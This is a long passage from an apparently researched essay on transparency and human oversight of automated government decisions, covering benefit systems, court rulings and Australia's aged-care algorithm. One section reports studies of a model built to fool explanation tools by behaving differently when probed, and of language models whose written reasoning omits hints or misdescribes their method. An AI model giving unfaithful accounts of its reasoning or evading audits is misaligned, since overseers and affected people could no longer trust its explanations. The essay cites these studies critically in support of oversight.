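Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, its programmers coded more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that were in neither federal nor state law. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and the state corrected it in March 2007. Some errors favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

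When staff knew a result was wrong, they entered fictitious data to get the right one, and officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. As a result, a claimant's file could be an unreliable record of the facts as well as the law.

Other choices were harder to call mistakes. The Colorado system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Citron requested the system's decision tables and the programmers' notes under freedom of information law, but received only a list of corrections, so she could not tell whether the question came from a programmer or a policy official. She thought the question was arguably a new rule that the state should have opened to public comment, but accepted that no agency can consult the public on every small interpretation that coding requires.

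She proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts, the people who entered them and the rule the program applied at each step. She also proposed that suppliers release the source code, and that independent policy experts write test cases with known answers for the agency to run before launch and whenever the policy changes.

The tests are probably the most useful of these proposals, since published code helps only if somebody reads it. A test case with an invented cancer patient whose income was above the unlawful limit would have exposed Colorado's error. But the experts have to work from the statute. Australia's employment department tested its penalty software against its own business rules, which were out of date.

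Software can also change a rule by limiting how officials can apply it. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* gives the example of a mandatory system that pushes officials' explanations into standard forms. If the form for a missed interview lists six excuses and a hospital stay is not among them, an officer will find it harder to accept that excuse, even though no written policy forbids it. The article calls for public consultation only on tools whose design contains substantive value judgements, not on every internal tool.

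### What courts have required

The Dutch government introduced a nitrogen programme in July 2015 to protect nature reserves from farm and traffic pollution. The government expected nitrogen levels to fall and let authorities use part of the expected reduction for new projects, such as livestock sheds and roads. Applicants had to use AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on each reserve. Environmental groups challenged permits for farms, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, gave an interim ruling on 17 May 2017.

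The court reasoned that objectors who face a black box are at a disadvantage in court because they cannot check how an authority reached its decision. As Benhadi (2019) summarises in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, an authority must therefore publish the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision in full, in good time and without being asked. This duty also applies when software makes only part of the decision.

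RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute that manages AERIUS, had examined the software and found that it worked correctly. This did not settle the dispute, because the objectors also questioned how fast nitrogen levels would fall and how much of that reduction the government could allocate to permits. In 2019 the court struck down the programme because it granted permits on the assumption that uncertain future improvements would happen, which the law did not allow.

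In the American case K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after its Medicaid programme cut their care budgets. The state called its formula a trade secret and revealed it only under a court order. The claimants' lawyers then discovered how poor the formula was, which the secrecy had largely kept the state itself from learning. The developers had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the court held that the state had violated due process, because the budget tool was unreliable and the notices did not tell people enough to challenge the cuts.

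France's Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC) that an agency that decides a case solely by algorithm must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the program handled her case. The agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. These rules make the agency responsible for using algorithms it can explain, but an agency might avoid them by having an official approve every result.

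In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what an adequate explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The company has to explain in plain terms which of her data it used and how. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against her right to the information.

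The Dutch and EU rulings are compatible because they serve different readers. An objector's expert needs the full data and assumptions to find a fault that affects thousands of cases, while a person who received a single refusal needs a short explanation of her own case. An agency has to provide both to help both readers.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions officials make with a system's advice. If a body uses a high-risk AI system, for example to assess a person's eligibility for benefits, she can ask the body to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

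The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law has delayed the rules for the relevant high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 depends on those rules, so people probably cannot rely on the right before then. The Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 86, although the data protection rule could still apply to it.

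### Law that a computer can run

Publishing rules as code makes it harder for an agency to lose track of the choices its programmers make. The term "rules as code" has no settled meaning, according to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law led by Mireille Hildebrandt. Some teams translate existing statutes into code. *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 OECD paper, envisages changing how governments make rules, so that they produce an official machine-readable version alongside the text. This is more ambitious, but a drafter who has to decide in code whether a hospital stay excuses an absence can then ask parliament to settle the question before the law passes.

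OpenFisca, the French tax and benefit software, lets programmers attach a legal reference and a starting date to each rule. An outsider can enter a household's details, run the calculation and trace a surprising figure to a particular provision. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko described in 2021, puts the code directly beneath the article of law it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can check the two together. Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions later, sometimes in another chapter, and Catala has a similar structure. When the researchers coded French family benefits in it, they found an error in the official implementation.

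In the income-support case, the general rule would end payment after a missed interview, and the exception would restore it if the claimant had a good reason for missing it. If a programmer left out the exception, that article of the statute would have no code beneath it, and a reviewer could easily notice the gap. The program still could not decide what counts as a good reason, so an official would have to enter the answer.

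Publication helps only if the agency runs the code it publishes. Outside volunteers often write such code by reading the law, and their version may differ from the one that calculates people's payments. An agency can deal with this by running the same test cases through both versions and publishing any differences.

### Readable models and later explanations

When a model learns from past cases, there is no statute to check its code against. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that agencies should use models people can read from the start. One of her examples predicts that a defendant will be arrested again if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from a Florida county, this model was about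 as accurate as the commercial sentencing tool COMPAS.

Anyone can check the list by hand and see what is objectionable about it. A defendant could object that it penalises him for being young and male, which a court may not want to do. He would find it much harder to make that objection to a secret score.

The alternative is to keep a complex model and add a tool that explains it. LIME, one widely used tool, makes many small changes to the facts of a case, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Rudin objects that such a formula only approximates the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the explanation doesn't show which cases those are.

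A model can also be deliberately built to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that classified real people by race but switched to a harmless factor when given the artificial cases that explanation tools generate. The tools then identified the harmless factor as the basis for the model's decisions. Few agencies would build such a model, but the experiment shows that an auditor who sees only the explanations can miss discrimination.

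Counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have altered the result, are more reliable because the agency can check them by running the model again with the changed fact. But several changes might have altered the result, so the agency has to choose which to mention, and it may pick one that the person cannot act on.

Language models write the most fluent explanations, which makes a false one harder to notice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, then examined the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers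 traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. It estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and answering a quiz differs from deciding a benefit claim, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the findings are a good reason against letting a language model refuse a claim and then accepting its explanation of why. It is safer to have the model put a recorded calculation into plain words, because an official can check the words against the record.

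### Rewriting "refused, risk score 0.71"

Suppose a woman applies for a rent allowance and receives the reply "refused, risk score 0.71". In this invented scheme, applicants qualify if their income averaged less than 400 a week over the previous eight weeks. The agency uses a simple statistical model to estimate the probability that an applicant has understated her income. The model starts at −1.1, adds 1.2 if she has two employers and adds 0.8 if she has moved house in the last six months. Both apply to her:

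x = −1.1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.9

score = 1 / (1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.71

This model is perfectly readable. The agency could even offer a correct counterfactual, because without the move x would be 0.1 and the score about 0.52. Yet moving house is not a ground for refusing a rent allowance. The score measures how closely she resembles earlier applicants who understated their income, while the law asks how much she earned. The agency may use the score to choose which claims to check, but then it has to check them. If an official did so and found that she earned too much, the notice could look like this:

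| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | We have refused your claim for rent allowance. |
| Rule | You qualify if your income averaged less than 400 a week over the eight weeks before you applied (section 12). |
| Facts | You earned 1,920 from the bakery and 1,440 from the school. You told us only about the bakery. |
| Source | Payroll reports that both employers sent to the tax office. |
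| Calculation | (1,920 + 1,440) ÷ 8 = 420, which is 20 above the limit. |
| What would change the result | You would qualify if your total for the eight weeks were below 3,200. If a report is wrong or includes pay for earlier weeks, send us your payslips. |
| Use of software | A program selected your claim for checking because you have two jobs and moved recently. An official then checked your income and made this decision. |

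If the school's figure includes 240 in holiday pay from before the eight weeks, and the scheme does not count such pay, her total is 3,120, her average is 390, and the agency should have granted the claim. She can work this out from the notice in a few minutes, but she could not have worked it out from the number 0.71.

Writing the notice also tests the decision, because an official who can put only the score under "Rule" has no lawful reason to refuse. The program can fill in most of the other rows from its records, so each case should take little extra work.

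### What agencies disclose in practice

In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner's office (OAIC) examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that have statutory power to automate decisions. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Only four disclosed that they used automation in decisions. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on when or how it automates decisions.

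The reviewers searched as an ordinary member of the public might, without asking the agencies anything. Some of the 19 agencies that disclosed no use may not automate any decisions, and the reviewers found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two of them. One regulator promised on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. The promise could still be true, because a fee calculator is not AI. OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every type of automation, including simple calculators, and list the decisions they use it for.

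Such omissions already matter under Australian law. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a person must not suffer from an unpublished rule or practice if she could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will also have to describe the personal information that computer programs use and the kinds of significant decisions those programs make. *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) explains this duty for companies, and the Attorney-General's Department lists it among the duties of government agencies. People will learn from these policies that a program was involved, but not why it refused them.

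Canada published a register of AI systems across its federal government in November 2025. It lists 409 systems at 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. About 86% of the systems are for government employees to use, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Departments usually described what a tool does and how much time it saves, but rarely how they train staff to interpret its output. For instance, the entry for the border agency's name-matching tool, which draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers, does not make clear whether a flag is only advice or requires an officer to act.

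Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, which the immigration department has used since 2018 to summarise visa applications, and did not find it under that name. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI. Whatever the department calls it, an applicant would want to know if an officer had read only a summary of their file. The researchers studied what departments wrote, so they cannot show how staff use the systems. No inventory could explain individual decisions either, but a lawyer who knows from a register that a tool exists can at least request its records.

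The immigration department has documented Canada's visa triage system, a separate program, much more fully. The system sorts applications by complexity and can find routine applicants eligible, but only officers refuse applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment and a peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The system uses a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, and the peer reviewers praised its transparency, but many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

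Applicants saw little of this transparency. One person said a friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter said his assets and financial situation were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", but not how much would have been enough. Other applicants compared bank balances, passports and waiting times to guess what officers wanted.

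These posts are weak evidence of how common such letters are. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts concerned this type of visa, and people with a problem are more likely to post. An officer also made the refusal, apparently using standard wording, and the software cannot have caused it because it does not refuse applications. A department can therefore choose a readable model, document it and have experts review it, and still not tell a traveller why it refused him permission to change planes in Toronto.

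The department does not show officers the triage rules or the system's analysis, to avoid swaying them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means an officer cannot tell an applicant why his file is in the slower queue.

### Objections to disclosure

Some agencies object to the work involved. Australia's Department of Education supports transparency but warned the OAIC that new publication duties should not create a poorly targeted burden. That concern is fair for elaborate entries about tools that transcribe meetings. But an agency that can stop someone's income should already know which rules its program applies, and publishing them adds little work.

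Officials also worry that people will game a rule once they know it. If the rule concerns real conduct, people who adapt to it are mostly doing what the agency wants. A claimant who learns that a hospital letter excuses an absence will send the letter. The risk is greater when a model relies on signs that are easy to manipulate, such as round numbers in an expense claim. A tax office can reasonably keep that sign secret while it chooses returns to audit. But when it disallows an expense, it should do so for a reason it can safely disclose, such as a missing receipt.

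Das and colleagues suggest that secrecy may also encourage gaming, because visa applicants who have to guess the criteria may present their finances strategically or misrepresent them. Officers would then have more to verify, which would slow down later applications. Das and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it is plausible when letters describe applicants' money as insufficient without giving the amount required.

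Security can justify more secrecy. Citron would not require the government to publish the code of systems such as the American "No Fly" list or, in some cases, to give advance notice. Even then, a judge or an independent inspector with clearance can examine the system, much as the EU court requires for trade secrets. The exception should cover only details that would help an attacker, and a benefits agency cannot claim it merely because it also investigates fraud.

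The last objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is usually small when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and income. Most of the data agencies hold about people are of this kind. The peer reviewers of the Canadian visa system recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision tree because it wanted a model it could explain. An agency in that position should measure how much accuracy a more complex model would add before giving up a readable one.

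Complex models have a clear advantage with images, speech and free text. Canada's environment department, for example, uses software to detect oil spills. It may be impossible to explain why a neural network marked a particular patch of sea, but an inspector can look at the image or send a boat to check. If the department then fines a ship's owner, it can cite the oil as its reason rather than the network's output.

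## Giving the reviewing official real power to disagree

An inspector who finds clean water where the software marked an oil slick can overrule the software. Officials who review benefit claims or care assessments are often in a weaker position. Some have no power to change the computer's result, and others have the power but only a couple of minutes to use it.

Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. In the income-support example, suppose the program proposes to refuse the woman who missed her interview, and a case officer must approve the refusal. The officer lacks authority if her manager expects her to approve every refusal where the absence has no excuse code. She lacks information if her screen doesn't show the hospital letter. She lacks competence if she has never learned that the statute allows a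 good reason for missing an interview, and she lacks time if she must clear 200 files that day. Any one of these gaps can turn the officer's approval into a formality, even though the file will still show that an official made the decision.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract with that person, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. Public agencies mostly rely on legal authorisation.

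Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign each result. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could point to its own employee's decision but could not explain a score that another company had calculated.

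For governments, the ruling suggests that a fraud score from a supplier or another agency may count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it, even though they formally decide. The court did not specify how heavily officials must rely on the score for it to count as a decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The draft keeps the three grounds but turns a person's right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also let a company automate a decision about a contract even if an employee could have made it. That change would matter little to agencies that act under statute. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

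Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the Act's right to an explanation, these duties start in December 2027 for benefits systems and probably don't cover hand-written rules.

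Britain has relaxed its version of the GDPR. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions, with tighter conditions where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", but does not specify how much time or information makes involvement meaningful. Ministers can decide by regulation which cases qualify, so the government could end up setting the standard for its own agencies.

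None of these laws expressly requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The American researcher Ben Green saw this as their central weakness. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. He proposed that an agency first produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval for the system.

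### Australia's aged care algorithm

The Australian government introduced Support at Home in November 2025 to pay for services that help older people stay in their homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level, and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue.

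The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels of ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget. The lowest level is worth A$10,731 a year and the highest A$78,106, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Being placed one level too low can cost a person about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

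In papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first identifies what the person can do, such as whether she can shower alone. The second accounts for how well her needs are already met, for example by a daughter who visits on weekdays. The third adds compounding factors, which make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the regression equations used in the third. An official called an assessment delegate then formally makes the decision.

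#### What the trial covered

From April 2023 the department ran a three-month trial in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new questions. It asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry whether the data were fit for building a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside the existing funding assessments in 2024–25, without directly setting anyone's funding. It did not review the modelling, and its scope excluded whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

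Taylor Fry found that some of the data was limited. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for using them. Few people took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. Taylor Fry urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely on the firm's opinion alone.

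The department later cited the trial in a reply it prepared for the launch, in case anyone asked how it knew the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The reply was that the algorithm was built on over 22,000 assessments. A large sample makes a formula more stable, but it does not show that the resulting funding meets people's needs. The Hindustan Times explains that the best test would compare the predicted level of support with the care people turned out to need and how they fared. The developers instead had experts estimate the right level from the answers.

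#### How assessors lost the override

Early guidance had promised assessors an override, as Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department issued a manual that limited it to short-term programmes and residential care. An assessor could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4 of home support. The override button stayed in the software, but anyone who pressed it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise departures from the guidance with the assessors' employers.

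The department called this a clarification based on legal advice. But a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, so assessors learned of it about a year and a half later.

The legal basis is section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which fixes the criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) objected that the section does not mention overrides. He sits on the parliamentary committee that examined the rules, and he said nobody had told it that assessors would lose this power. The department interpreted the criteria as too prescriptive to allow a different level, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no authority to substitute one. Scarr's complaint about parliament still has force, since a committee could read the criteria carefully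 and not realise that they ended assessors' discretion.

#### The argument from consistency

The department's main defence is that people with similar needs should receive the same funding. Without an override, an older woman's funding level does not depend on whether a generous or a strict assessor visits her. This is the noise argument for automation, and it is stronger when money is limited. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. If assessors raised 5,000 people by one level worth A$10,000 a year, the increases would cost A$50 million a year, and much of that money might go to the families who argued hardest.

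But an algorithm can treat people alike only on the factors its questions cover, and consistency does not help people when the algorithm keeps making the same mistake about them. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because, as Liao reports, the tool had repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were deteriorating.

Assessors also still differ in the answers they enter. They can change those answers, so an assessor who thinks a level is too low might adjust them until it rises. There is no evidence that this is common in Australia, but benefit staff in Colorado did much the same when they entered fictitious data. If assessors could openly override the level and give a written reason, the file would at least be accurate.

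### Why successful reviews do not give an error rate

An older person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao counted 989 such requests under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old one. By early June 2026 the department had dealt with 606 of them.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
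| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not reported | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |

The department reportedly affirmed or changed 224 decisions, of which it changed 132 (59%). That is far too high an estimate of the algorithm's error rate, because people mostly ask for a review when they have reason to think their level is too low.

Dividing by all assessments would be just as misleading. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace it would complete about 117,000 in seven months, and 132 changes would be roughly 0.1% of them. That calculation counts everyone who did not complain as correctly assessed, including people who were too ill to write to the department in time and people who received more than they needed and had no reason to object.

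The outcomes also don't distinguish between different faults. The department may have changed a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer, which reveals little about the algorithm. And if the reviewing official has to apply the same rules as the algorithm, "affirmed" may mean only that the algorithm followed them. To estimate the error rate, the department would need clinicians to assess a random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's result. At least two clinicians should assess each person, because clinicians also disagree with each other.

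### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the new review route

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

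Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in his report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has supplied more than 150 examples of wrong results. These cases are good grounds for an independent clinical study, but they cannot show how common such errors are. Anderson mainly criticises the department's handling of the law, the explanations and the safeguards. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that the department had not understood the legal framework it created, and might still not understand it.

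Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had said in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because the algorithm was simple enough to examine but the department had not published enough for anyone to do so. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson thought it was still unclear whether experts could use this to reproduce people's results.

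The report also weakened one defence of the existing arrangement, the department's claim that skilled assessors supply the clinical judgement when they fill in the tool. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have. This is a reason for caution about letting assessors override the algorithm, and also a reason to doubt the algorithm's results, since the assessors' answers determine them.

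Anderson recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Senate had already passed a similar bill on 2 July 2026, sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and an independent senator, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overrule the tool, require decision notices to explain how officials used it, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a backdated reassessment. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In November an interim report from a Senate committee again urged the government to allow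 overrides at the point of assessment.

The Senate bill would let an assessor overrule the tool when it has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Overrides would then only raise spending, unless the government reduced the amounts or made people wait longer. Allowing overrides in both directions would have a more balanced effect on the budget, but it would let a strict assessor cut someone's care. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors raise a person's level themselves and require a second clinician to approve any reduction.

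On the morning of the Senate vote, the government announced a narrower alternative for "outlier" cases. Assessors could refer to the department any result that seemed wrong. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. Central reviewers could compare many cases and apply a common standard, so the route keeps some of the consistency the department values. But they will not have met the person and will depend on what the assessor writes down. Anderson doubted that the route announced in July would be enough. It would help to publish how many cases assessors refer, how long the answers take and how often the department changes the result.

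### What happens when people check a computer

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether an override at the point of assessment would achieve much, partly because researchers have compared different things. Green's view that people cannot oversee algorithms implies that it would achieve little.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read about teachers whose contracts a school might not renew, along with a prediction of each teacher's performance attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, even when other evidence pointed the other way. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when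 it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this stereotype effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results are evidence against the idea that officials defer more to computers than to people. They do not show that officials catch errors, because a reviewer who trusts a faulty algorithm as much as a competent colleague will still approve its mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this more directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a discriminatory system. They followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice.

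Experiments with language models have found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct advice. This suggests that a training course alone is a weak safeguard, though the study was small and had no group working without advice to compare against.

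Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave included a group without AI in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a language model, which the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong on each puzzle. In the first experiment, access to the model raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects held for a model that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be:

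0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15 = 21 percentage points

In the 10% of cases where the model is wrong, people would do worse than if they had never seen its answer, and those cases are the reason for having a reviewer. An agency that looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that its officials and software work well together. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results but did not remove the effect. The size of the effect may be different for officials, because case files differ from puzzles and officials know their own field.

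The effort required to disagree also affects whether reviewers do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged instead of just reporting it. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. An agency that wants honest disagreement should make an override about as easy as an approval, because an official who has to write a page to disagree but can agree with one click has a reason to agree.

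### When overrides improve decisions

The strongest evidence for letting officials disagree comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare risk score used in Pennsylvania. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores, and for a time nobody noticed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the hotline staff's decisions. The staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where a supervisor had to approve the override.

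This natural experiment used real cases, which makes it more convincing than a laboratory task, although the researchers could not randomise the errors. The staff had also heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could check the score against other information. In a later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9% with the staff's decisions, and would have been 20% if the office had followed the tool alone.

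American judges did less well in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less than other judges to dramatic details of a case.

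Overrides can also bring back the bias that an agency hoped to remove. In Kentucky, judges were advised to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants when both had moderate scores.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps to reconcile these findings. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

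An override is most useful when the official knows a relevant fact that is missing from the program's data. For example, an assessor may have watched an older woman struggle with her kettle, or an officer may have a hospital letter. An official who reweighs the same facts and feels that the score is too high is more likely to add noise or bias. Agencies should therefore leave officials free to disagree, and officials should name the fact that led them to do so.

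### The official who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, because they are responsible for the system even if they have little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

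One of her cases is a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking away. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at a task that people are known to do badly, because it requires constant attention to a machine that rarely needs help.

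A case officer who approves 200 refusals a day is in a similar position. If one turns out to be unlawful, her name is on it, and her managers can say a trained official made the decision. In the IAT, the assessor has to face the older person and the delegate formally decides, but neither can change the level. An agency can also gain from keeping a reviewer who rarely changes anything, because her presence makes an automated decision look like a human one. The officers in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework made automatic cancellations look like human decisions.

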